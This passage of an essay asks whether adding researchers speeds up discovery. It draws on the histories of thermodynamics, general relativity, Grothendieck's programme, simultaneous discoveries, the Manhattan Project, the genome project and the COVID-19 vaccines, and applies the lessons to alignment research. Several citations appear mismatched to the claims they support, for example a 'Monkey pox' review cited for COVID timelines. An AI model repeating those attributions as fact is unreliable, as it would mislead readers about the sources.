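The numbers of people in the small groups are roughly based on the names that appear in histories. The numbers for quantum mechanics and information theory are little more than guesses. The theory that took the least time had one of the smallest groups, but the problems differed so much in difficulty that we can infer almost nothing from this about the effect of adding people. The reasons each theory took as long as it did are more informative.

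### Thermodynamics

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that no engine can get more work out of heat than an ideal one that can also run in reverse. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains that his theory assumed heat is never created or destroyed, which was the usual view at the time. Progress depended on giving up that assumption while keeping the limit on engines.

Émile Clapeyron put the theory into equations and diagrams, and in 1848 Lord Kelvin saw that it could define an absolute scale of temperature. Meanwhile James Joule was measuring how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius split Carnot's principle in two, so that an engine could turn some heat into work and still obey Carnot's limit. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* reports that Kelvin accepted the new basis a year later.

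Carnot himself may have had the missing idea long before. *A simple model for Carnot heat engines* (2008) quotes his unpublished notes, which call heat "nothing but motive power, or rather another form of motion". He died in 1832, and neither Clausius nor Kelvin had the notes. The paper credits Carnot with both laws of thermodynamics, which seems too generous, because writing down an idea is much easier than rebuilding a theory around it. *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Reflexions'* (2025) calls him the "forefather" of thermodynamics and Clausius and Kelvin its fathers. Even so, for at least 18 of the 26 years before 1850, somebody had already thought of the crucial step. One colleague who read the notes and continued the work might have saved some of those years.

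Clausius then took another 15 years to define entropy, which *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) takes as a sign that the step was far from trivial. He had much of the mathematics by 1854. According to *The different paths to entropy* (2012), he analysed Carnot's ideal engine that year as two linked changes, heat turning into work and heat moving between hot and cold, and extended the result to any reversible cycle. The last 11 years may reflect how hard it was to see what the result meant, or just a lack of urgency.

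### Quantum mechanics and information theory

Quantum mechanics relied more on experiments. Max Planck explained the light from hot objects in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in separate amounts. Niels Bohr used the idea in 1913 to explain the colours of light hydrogen gives off, but his model failed for helium. For a decade, physicists kept measuring effects their makeshift rules couldn't predict. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced complete theories in 1925 and 1926, and Heisenberg added the uncertainty principle in 1927.

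By then the field had dozens of active theorists who read and argued with one another. According to a Caltech article on Einstein's correspondence, discussions with Einstein partly inspired Schrödinger's equations. Heisenberg traced the uncertainty principle to a conversation with Einstein almost a year earlier. Collaboration also had risks, and one of Einstein's experimental partners, Emil Rupp, invented his data. The final theory came together in about two years, much faster than anything before it. That could be because the field had grown, or because the decisive clues had arrived and attracted more people.

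Information theory began as an engineering question. Harry Nyquist studied the speed of telegraphs in 1924, and Ralph Hartley proposed a way to measure information in 1928. Claude Shannon founded the theory in 1948 with a formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry. *Capacities of Quantum Channels and How to Find Them* describes the theory's two founding theorems. One gives the limit on how far a sender can compress a message, and the other gives the amount of redundancy the message needs to survive the noise.

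Most of the ingredients already existed in the 1920s. *A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) points out that Morse code uses the fact that some letters are more common than others. Physicists had a formula for entropy much like Shannon's, and *A Survey on Quantum Channel Capacities* (2018) notes that John von Neumann worked out a quantum version in the 1930s and later suggested the name "entropy" for Shannon's. The references in *Delays and the Capacity of Continuous-time Channels* (2011) place all three papers in the same company journal, so poor communication between engineers doesn't explain the delay either.

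The missing step was probably to treat a message as a random choice among possible messages and ask what happens when messages get very long. No experiment had to come first. Few people seem to have been working on the general question between 1928 and the 1940s, so the 20-year gap is a poor measure of how much of the work had to be done in sequence.

### Einstein and Grossmann

General relativity is the easiest case to follow closely because one of Einstein's research notebooks survives. The theory went through three main steps, each of which needed the one before:

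- In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.
- By 1912 he had decided to describe gravity by the metric, a set of ten quantities at each point that determine distances and times.
- In November 1915 he found the field equations, which say how matter determines the metric.

Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, writes that after the first step Einstein worked mainly on quantum problems until 1911. He published nothing more about gravity in that time, although he later recalled that he had "pondered ceaselessly" on it. He therefore worked on gravity only part-time for about half of the eight years.

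When Einstein moved to Zurich in August 1912, he wanted equations that keep the same form in any system of coordinates, a property called general covariance. He didn't know the mathematics for this. A mutual friend remembered him telling Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who now taught geometry there, "Grossmann, you must help me, otherwise I'll go crazy!" Grossmann searched the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann, Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had already solved the mathematical problem, with the most important paper published in 1901.

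Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, argues that Grossmann did more than find the literature, which is what Einstein later mainly credited him with. Grossmann recognised what kind of mathematical object the metric was, rewrote the existing calculus in a more general form, and proved that Einstein's law for the energy and momentum of matter held in all coordinate systems. He may also have reinvented the Ricci tensor, a measure of curvature that appears in the final equations.

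The pair also drew on a second line of work. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *History*, an article for Nature News, describe how Hermann Minkowski combined energy and momentum into one quantity in 1907–8, Max Laue built a general mechanics on it in 1911, and Friedrich Kottler extended Laue's mathematics to curved spacetime in 1912. None of them needed Einstein's results on gravity. In the task graph, other people had finished two long branches by the time the main chain reached them. Inventing that mathematics himself would have taken Einstein many more years.

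### The wrong turn

Late in 1912 Einstein tried equations built from Riemann's measure of curvature. His first version implied that matter has the same density everywhere, so it couldn't describe even a single star. He added a term to fix this, and Straumann points out that the result was the final theory's equation for weak gravity. But Einstein rejected it because it made space slightly curved where gravity is weak and unchanging, and he was convinced that such space must be flat. He had warned in an earlier paper that this assumption might be wrong.

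Einstein and Grossmann also considered the equations that Einstein later published on 4 November 1915. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, trace the rejection of these equations to a misunderstanding about coordinates. Einstein treated one choice of coordinates as a permanent part of the theory, whereas physicists now choose whichever coordinates suit the problem. As a result, the equations appeared to him to fail for rotating observers.

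In June 1913 the two friends published a different set of equations, which lacked general covariance. Historians call this the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein and his friend Michele Besso did the calculation that summer, the new theory accounted for only 18 of them. In August Besso warned Einstein that the theory also failed for rotation. Einstein ignored the warning, and found the same failure himself in September 1915.

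A good measurement of how much the Sun bends starlight might have exposed the error sooner, because the *Entwurf* theory predicted only half as much bending as the final one. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him.

Straumann says that the wrong decision delayed Einstein by almost three years. Janssen and Renn view the detour more favourably and compare the *Entwurf* theory to the scaffold for an arch. In their account, Einstein reached the new equations by changing one definition within the old framework, where he had learned how to make such equations conserve energy. He also calculated Mercury's orbit very quickly in November 1915 because he could adapt his earlier work with Besso.

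If Straumann is right that Einstein missed the final theory by "a hair's breadth" in 1912, somebody could have saved him nearly all of the lost time by persuading him that space need not be flat. If Janssen and Renn are right, he would still have needed much of what he learned from the *Entwurf* theory, so less time would have been saved. On either account, the theory could have taken less than eight years. After the part-time years and before the wrong turn, Einstein took less than two years to get from his first serious attempt to equations very close to the final ones.

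### Hilbert's half-year

The case of David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, gives some idea of what another strong researcher could have added. He invited Einstein to lecture at Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and then began his own search for the equations. He presented his result on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final version. Renn and Stachel (2007), in *Hilbert's Foundation of Physics*, call it a "legend" that Hilbert needed half a year to do what had taken Einstein eight years.

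In *The Relativity of Discovery*, Sauer (1998) shows that Hilbert started from Einstein's existing theory, combined it with Gustav Mie's theory of the electron, and could call on Emmy Noether for help with the mathematics. Hilbert had not finished by 20 November. The printer stamped the proofs of his paper on 6 December, and they still lack the explicit field equations. Janssen and Renn add that the theory in the proofs was not generally covariant, because Hilbert had accepted Einstein's faulty 1913 argument that no such theory could work.

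Hilbert's work was therefore not an independent attempt. He learned the theory from Einstein and adopted one of its main errors. He may still have sped Einstein up. Einstein knew that Hilbert had found a flaw in his work, and Janssen and Renn suspect that fear of losing the race made Einstein publish prematurely in November, which would explain why he had to correct the equations twice in three weeks. But he had already lost confidence in the old equations by then, so the race probably saved weeks or months at most.

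An earlier start might have saved more time. Göttingen's mathematicians heard a report on the *Entwurf* theory in December 1913, a year and a half before Einstein's lectures. If Hilbert had taken up the problem then, he might have found the errors in 1914, or he might have accepted them for an extra year. Besso's experience suggests that after an error was found, somebody still had to convince Einstein or be able to continue the work without him.

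### Grothendieck's programme

In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. Mathematicians hoped to prove them with cohomology, a tool that describes a shape by features such as its holes, but none of the existing kinds worked, so they needed a new one. *Short Steps in Noncommutative Geometry* (2019) names Jean-Pierre Serre, Claude Chevalley and Masayoshi Nagata among those who tried related approaches in the 1950s.

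At a congress in 1958, Grothendieck introduced schemes, a much more general kind of geometric object, and set out in a few pages a programme for proving the conjectures. He had given no earlier hint of this, according to *La variable complexe dans la premiere decennie de l'oeuvre grothendieckienne* (2020). The programme gave a whole group work to do. *To the Memory of Alexander Grothendieck* (2016) describes seminar sessions that ran for ten to 12 hours, and says that Jean Dieudonné turned improvised notes into finished text while Grothendieck found each member a suitable subject. Grothendieck wrote the main treatise with Dieudonné, and his seminar with his students produced more than 5,000 further pages, according to *A truncated manuscript* (2023).

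The main steps still had to come in order. Grothendieck needed schemes before he, Michael Artin and Jean-Louis Verdier could develop the new cohomology in the seminar of 1963–64. His former student Pierre Deligne needed that cohomology to prove the last of the conjectures in 1973, three years after Grothendieck resigned from the institute. *Weil Conjectures I* (Deligne, 2018), a translation of the proof, cites three parts of the seminar and a 1939 number theory paper by Robert Rankin, which came from well outside the programme.

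Einstein and Grothendieck each chose the direction of their work, but neither developed his theory alone. Einstein relied on Grossmann and Besso throughout the difficult years, although the physicist Wolfgang Pauli said he had worked out general relativity alone. Grothendieck wrote of "a vast unifying vision born in me", but his group resembled Mills's surgical team on a much larger scale, and one person could hardly have written its thousands of pages in the same time. Both histories support Soares's observation that helpers mostly follow a leader's direction.

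### How much can five cases show?

All five theories succeeded, which is why people remember them. Einstein spent much of the second half of his career looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. Hilbert hoped in 1915 that his equations would also explain the electron, but they didn't. A fair sample would include such attempts, many of which have no finishing date. The range of eight to 41 years therefore covers only successful work, and can't be used to estimate how often such work succeeds.

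Theories with an obvious founder are also more likely to become famous. A framework that grew gradually out of many laboratories has no clear founding paper, so it rarely appears on such lists. The usual stories about the theories that do appear leave out helpers. Janssen and Renn mention half a dozen people besides Grossmann who contributed to general relativity, and Inside the Perimeter's *The lone genius* adds the mathematician Paul Bernays, whose advice in 1914 led Einstein and Grossmann to a more powerful method. Both omissions make founding a theory look more like one person's work than it was.

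The starting dates are chosen in hindsight. General relativity took eight years counting from 1907, but just over three counting from Einstein's arrival in Zurich in 1912. Astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained motion since 1859, and counting from then gives 56 years. Someone can usually find a starting date to support the claim that new theories always take decades, or the claim that they don't.

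The most serious problem is that work done by a small group looks serial whether or not it had to be. A person working alone needs one calendar year for each researcher-year, even on a task that ten people could have shared. Einstein can't have spent more than eight researcher-years on general relativity, and everyone else who worked on it directly probably added only a few. That is about ten researcher-years in eight calendar years, so the project appears to have had almost nothing for a second person to do, but it would appear that way even if the work could have been shared. The historian Diana Kormos-Buchwald told Caltech that others would probably have made Einstein's discoveries too, and that it is "not a matter of if they would have, but when". Ten Einsteins starting in 1907 might have finished in 1909 or in 1914, and we can't infer which from the work of one.

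## What do simultaneous discoveries show about the order of discoveries?

Two or more people sometimes make the same discovery independently, often at nearly the same time. Sociologists call such a discovery a "multiple". Multiples are the closest history comes to repeating an experiment. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876.

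If nobody finds something for centuries and then two people find it within a few years of each other, its last prerequisite had probably only just become available. If most discoveries wait for prerequisites, they come in a partly fixed order, and extra people can't finish a step before the earlier steps are done. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Hiring more researchers can help meet the second condition.

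Merton had gone further in 1961, claiming that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that others later rediscovered.

### What counts as the same discovery?

For a long time, the evidence on simultaneous discoveries consisted of lists. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 cases taken from histories of science, but many were hardly simultaneous. One was the principle of hydrostatics, which they credited to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. Another was the mechanical equivalent of heat, for which they listed Carnot's unpublished idea beside Joule's later work.

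Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, reviews the long argument over lists of simultaneous discoveries. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had counted different inventions as the same one because they shared a name, as with the four telegraphs on their list. Merton later collected 264 cases and the psychologist Dean Simonton collected 579, but neither published his list.

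Bikard's way out was to let other scientists decide. When two teams deserve credit for the same finding, later papers tend to cite them side by side. He counted two papers as twins if they met four conditions:

- They had no author in common.
- They appeared no more than one calendar year apart.
- More than half of the papers that cited either of them cited both.
- Every paper he could check that cited both did so in the same place, such as inside one pair of brackets.

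Bikard started from the references in 15 leading journals and found 720 such pairs, almost all in the life sciences. In one case, teams in San Diego, Philadelphia and Seattle discovered within a few months that certain immune cells need help from another kind of cell to remember an infection. He also asked ten of the discoverers how they had made their discovery. Nine mentioned the twin paper without prompting, and the tenth said the other team had stolen his idea.

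The conditions measure shared credit, so they can't rule out theft or a tip from a colleague. Bikard made them strict, so they also miss many real simultaneous discoveries. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) applies the same principle to a larger collection. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the collection contains 10,927 pairs and four measures of similarity, so users can choose how alike two papers must be.

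### How common are multiples?

A list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't show how many other discoveries were made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often more than one discoverer independently finds the same thing.

| Field | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, 1966 | Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to their current project | About 2.5% of projects |
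| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Hill and Stein used a database where teams deposit protein structures confidentially before publication | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Painter and colleagues looked for lasting new technical terms that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected rulings on who had invented something first | About 0.02% of applications |

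The first figure is partly a guess. Only 1.2% of Hagstrom's academics said somebody had already beaten them, and Clancy doubled this because the average project was probably half finished. He thinks the third figure is too high, because one author may have introduced the same term in two papers.

If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making a given discovery each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%, so the discovery is far from inevitable. But important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the extra people raise the yearly chance to 10%, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that somebody else would be fairly certain to make the major discoveries, but not the minor ones, and that the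 discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody recognises beforehand.

Wars provide another test, because if discoveries came in a fixed order, two communities that couldn't communicate should still have found much the same things. When the First World War cut off most scientific contact between the two sides, the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had barely touched. The American Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before a Soviet colleague gave him access to research on it. These cases suggest that many discoveries can come in more than one order, though they don't show whether the central ones can.

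### Could chance produce the same pattern?

The historian Derek de Solla Price explained multiples without any prerequisites. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The number of hands on an apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events. If the average is m hands per apple, the probability of exactly k hands is

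e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose 1,000 men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, where the men stand for researchers and the apples for discoveries. On average, about 368 apples are reached for by no one, 368 by one man, 184 by two, 61 by three, 15 by four and four by five or more. Merton's list of simultaneous discoveries has similar proportions, so discoveries don't seem to need a fixed order for simultaneous discovery to be common.

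However, a strict order can produce the same proportions. The ten teams described earlier each need five years on average for a step and share every result. After one team finishes, the other nine continue until they hear about it. Together, those nine would finish at a rate of 1.8 a year, so if they hear after about four and a half months, an average of 0.67 more teams will complete the same step. The table compares the two models with Merton's cases.

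| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Price's apples | Strict sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 or more | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The counts therefore can't show whether discoveries have a fixed order. Both models also predict too few cases with five or more discoverers, probably because they assume every problem gets equal attention.

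Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports that chance best explained the 579 cases of simultaneous discovery he studied, followed by the state of knowledge at the time. He also estimated that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. But his later simulations showed that different chance models can fit the observed cases equally well and still give different estimates of that share.

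Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed that multiples result from poor communication. In their model, one discovery makes further discoveries of the same thing less likely, because the news spreads and others stop looking. Simonton replied that when he fitted such a model to all three lists, the effect was tiny and in the opposite direction.

Communication keeps the gaps between independent discoveries short, because nobody can discover a result independently once everyone knows it. A short gap is therefore weak evidence that a prerequisite had just become available. Finding more short gaps than expected by chance would be better evidence.

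*Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?* (Lipton, 2011) presents a calculation of this kind by the computer scientist Ken Regan. In five famous cases where two people proved the same theorem, the proofs came roughly 25 years after someone had clearly stated the problem. If proofs arrive at random, on average once every 25 years, the chance of a second within a year of the first is 1 − e^(−1/25), or about 4%. That is close to the rates in Clancy's review, so ordinary multiples may need no further explanation. Lipton suspected that the true rate for big results in his own fields was higher.

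Chance can't plausibly explain the most extreme cases. In the autumn of 1984, four groups submitted announcements of the same new way to tell knots apart, now called the HOMFLY polynomial, within days of each other. A reader of Lipton's post thought mathematicians could easily have found it in the 1960s. If so, and if such discoveries arrived at random about once every 20 years, the chance of three more within two weeks of the first would be about one in 850 million. People remember this case because it is so extreme, but such a coincidence would be unlikely across any realistic number of theorems. All four groups were inspired by a related polynomial that Vaughan Jones had found earlier that year.

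The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in the comments that new results often turn a hopeless problem into a reasonable one by improving the available tools. A random model can include this by raising the chance of success when a new tool appears, but then discoveries in that model have prerequisites too.

### Computability in 1936

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement of basic logic is provable. To show that none exists, someone first had to define "mechanical procedure". Alonzo Church at Princeton published a definition and a proof that no such procedure exists in the spring of 1936. Alan Turing in Cambridge had nearly finished his own proof, based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, when he learned of Church's. That autumn Emil Post in New York, who knew of Church's work but not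 Turing's, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks them. His system is almost the same as Turing's machine.

All three drew on Hilbert's programme to put mathematics on secure foundations. Church and Turing also used ideas from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. One of Lipton's readers concluded that a solution could only have appeared after 1931.

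Post's earlier work makes this doubtful. By 1921 he had reached much of Gödel's result and had argued that some problems have no mechanical solution. He didn't publish because he thought he first needed a more convincing analysis of what a procedure could be. Gödel's proof probably made the answer much easier to find and to accept, but Post had found most of it without that proof. If others had been working with him, the field might have had the answer years earlier.

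Turing's work was also valuable even though Church's came first. Gödel doubted that Church's definition covered every possible procedure until he saw Turing's machine.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Researchers found a way to avoid this twice, first in secret at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and then in public in the United States. GCHQ didn't reveal its work until 1997.

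| Step | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared secret is needed | Ellis, 1970 | Merkle, 1974; Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| A way for two people to create a shared key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

The general idea came first both times, but the two practical methods followed in opposite orders. In a task graph, both methods would depend on the idea but not on each other.

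The mathematics behind the factoring method was about 200 years old, but such methods weren't practical without computers. People also had little reason to look for an alternative to distributing secret keys until growing communication networks made it expensive. At GCHQ, it took almost four more years to find a working method after James Ellis showed that the idea was possible. Ellis didn't know enough number theory to make it work, and his colleagues hadn't managed it either. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined, found a method within a day of hearing about the problem.

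### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Alignment has had at least one nearly simultaneous discovery. Interpretability researchers had long been frustrated that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported separating some of these mixed signals in small language models with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to describe a model's internal activity using only a few features at a time from a long list. About three weeks later, a team at Anthropic reported a similar result for a very small language model, splitting the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

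Both groups drew on a 2022 Anthropic paper about "superposition", the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Both also knew of a December 2022 interim report in which Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had tried sparse autoencoders on artificial data. Sharkey was one of Cunningham's co-authors. The two groups were therefore following the same plan, though they worked separately, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the next step was inevitable than two fully independent discoveries would be.

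The technique was much older. Neuroscientists had used similar methods in the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied one to a language model in 2021, with much less effect on the field. The work on superposition seems to have given researchers a clear reason to try the technique, and two groups succeeded only about a year later.

### What do multiples imply for hiring?

The gap between two discoveries roughly measures how much time the first team saved. If Cunningham's group had never started, the field would have waited about three weeks longer for the basic result. Bikard's twin papers came out 1.8 months apart on average, though his criteria for twins excluded long gaps. Adding a team to a problem that several others are about to solve will usually save weeks or months.

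A larger field also produces more duplicate discoveries. With ten teams in the strict sequence, the first success at each step comes after six months on average, and 0.67 other teams repeat it before hearing about it. With 100 teams, the first success comes after 18 days, more than five months sooner, but about seven other teams repeat it.

Merton argued that such repetition isn't always wasteful, because it makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a result. He also pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed. If ten groups were needed for a good chance of success, a funder who cut nine as duplicates might get no answer. He didn't know how to calculate the right number of groups for a given problem.

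Simultaneous discoveries suggest that people make a discovery quickly once its prerequisites exist and several groups are looking for it. Most of the wait would then come before that point. More alignment researchers could shorten that wait if the missing prerequisite is another alignment result, or if nobody has yet thought to ask the right question. They could do little if the field is waiting for a new kind of AI system to study.

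But simultaneous discoveries are a biased sample, because a step that only one person is working on seldom has two discoverers. Post's problem remained open for 15 years after he had most of the answer, and Ellis's idea went almost four years without a practical method. In such cases one more researcher can save years, if that person knows something the others don't. GCHQ already had plenty of cryptographers when it hired Cocks, but he had studied number theory.

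## When have large parallel efforts sped up research?

Clifford Cocks solved GCHQ's problem alone, within a day. People who think numbers can make up for time usually cite much larger efforts. One reader of Soares's 2023 post said all the examples they could think of in which brilliant people joined forces had been great successes. Another replied that people remember the projects that worked, and mentioned several that hadn't, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The table lists four well-known successes and two disappointments.

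| Project | People | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | About 500,000 in all, 125,310 at the peak | $2 billion | Under 3 years, 1942–45 |
| Human Genome Project | More than 2,000 researchers | About $3 billion | 13 years, 1990–2003 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, US programme | Six companies, plus over 70,000 volunteers in the two leading trials | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 | About 11 months |
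| First Polymath project (mathematics) | 27 contributors | Almost nothing | 37 days |
| Fifth Generation project | About 100 researchers at its central institute | About $400 million | 10 years, 1982–92 |
| War on Cancer | Research groups across the US | $1.6 billion for the first three years | Campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976 |

### The atomic bomb

Very few of the half a million people who worked on the Manhattan Project did research. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Most of them built or ran the factories that made its uranium and plutonium. Each month, 17 to 20% of construction workers left, so many of the people in the total were replacements. Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, never employed more than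 a couple of thousand people, even including its related sites.

The builders could start in 1942 because physicists had discovered fission four years earlier and already knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle. But large gaps in their knowledge remained. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. In April 1943, experiments had not yet fully confirmed that a bomb could work, though failure was extremely unlikely, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the official history of Los Alamos.

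Groves responded by starting on the factories before the research behind them was complete, and by funding several methods at once. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had warned in 1942 that dropping any of the five methods then under consideration might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He thought unforeseen delays could make one method six months or a year slower than another, which is a reasonable estimate of the delay a wrong choice would have caused. Lenfle thinks that managers with more time would have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would then probably have taken years longer.

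The best-known benefit of this policy came in 1944. Los Alamos had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. But plutonium from the first large reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so the bomb would have fizzled before the pieces met. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July. A small group had been working since 1943 on implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks, and the scientists successfully tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945.

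The small group had a head start of about 15 months. Without it, the plutonium bomb might have come up to 15 months later, though probably less, because a large group could have caught up faster. But the first bomb used in the war, dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, was a uranium gun bomb, which didn't need implosion. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Groves told the army in August 1944 to expect one bomb of this type by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Implosion therefore brought the first nuclear explosion forward by only a few weeks, and mainly let the United States build more bombs sooner.

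The uranium bomb was also in trouble by the spring of 1944, because neither of the two main methods of enriching uranium had made it pure enough. Oppenheimer suggested adding a third method, which the project's leaders had rejected at the start, and feeding its slightly enriched uranium into the other plants. This worked because all the plants made the same material at different levels of purity. Lenfle points out that writers on parallel projects, including Nelson, usually imagine managers picking one winner from competing methods, whereas the bomb project succeeded by combining them.

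The physicist Philip Abelson, who developed the third method, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant* that testimony to Congress credited the extra plant with shortening the war by seven days. The plant cost $25 million. Wellerstein estimates that the United States spent about $300 billion on the war, or more than $200 million a day, so the plant would have been worth building even if it had saved only a few hours.

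### The human genome

The Human Genome Project set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA, and its leaders could give each centre a different part of the sequence. According to yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?*, the sequencing centres shared out the chromosomes, and one British centre took almost a third of the genome. The centres could work at the same time because one working on chromosome 1 didn't have to wait for results from chromosome 22.

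Even so, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* that the centres had read less than 15% of the genome by February 1999, more than eight years after the project started. Researchers had spent much of that time mapping where each piece of DNA belonged and developing the machines and software. Until then, attempts to raise a centre's output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. Once the methods were ready, the centres agreed to raise output about tenfold within months, and they released a draft in June 2000.

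In the mid-1980s, the best-equipped laboratories could read about 1,000 letters a day. By January 2000, the 20 centres together were reading 1,000 a second, which is 86,400 times as fast. Having 20 centres instead of one accounts for a factor of only 20, and the remaining factor of about 4,300 came from better methods and much larger operations at each centre. If the project had hired all its sequencing staff in 1990, most of them would have spent the decade working with slow machines.

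The last step, joining thousands of separately assembled segments by computer, was also hard to divide. A small group of programmers did it in a few months. Green, Watson and Collins (2015) admit in *Twenty-five years of big biology* that the planners were late to recognise the need for this step.

People disagree about how much time competition saved. In May 1998, Craig Venter and the company that became Celera Genomics announced that they would sequence the genome themselves. That autumn, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by 2001. It later brought the draft forward by another 18 months. In Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*, an official at the American genome institute said "it would not have happened" without Celera. But Francis Collins, the institute's director, says in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) that the public centres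 could go faster and would have done so anyway. Another scientist there says the public project was already two years ahead of schedule. Competition may therefore have saved between a few months and two years, and the draft is the part most likely to have come early because of it.

Celera wasn't a fully independent second attempt either. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, its critics argued that it could not have finished in three years without the public project's data. The public project's finishing date also depends on what counts as finished. The American genome institute, NHGRI, says the 2003 sequence covered 92% of the genome. The machines of the time couldn't read the rest, much of which was highly repetitive, and another group didn't fill the gaps until 2022.

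### COVID-19 vaccines

A vaccine normally takes ten years or more to develop. In 2020 the first American authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine came 326 days after the virus emerged, according to *Monkey pox*, a review of lessons from the pandemic. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains how the American programme saved time. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and some did animal studies alongside human trials. The government also paid for large-scale production before anyone knew which vaccines worked, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. It backed six vaccines of several types, and two were authorised by the end of January 2021.

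Large vaccine trials are a good example of people replacing time. A trial can end only when enough volunteers have caught the disease to show whether the vaccine protects against it, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait for those cases. But the companies couldn't shorten the weeks between the two doses or the roughly two months of safety monitoring that followed, and they still tested each vaccine on a small group before starting a large trial.

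Part of the nine-year saving came from earlier research rather than from the overlap. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* says that researchers could quickly choose the virus's spike protein as their target because they had studied the related viruses behind SARS and MERS. They also had a way to deliver it. Moderna, BioNTech and CureVac had been working for over a decade on mRNA, the genetic instructions used in the first vaccines, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*. This earlier work let Moderna and its government partners settle their design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

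A fairer comparison starts with that first volunteer. Moderna took nine months to get from there to authorisation, which normally takes several years, so money, urgency and overlap probably saved several years. HIV shows how much the earlier research mattered. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, after many trials, there was still no vaccine that worked, because HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells.

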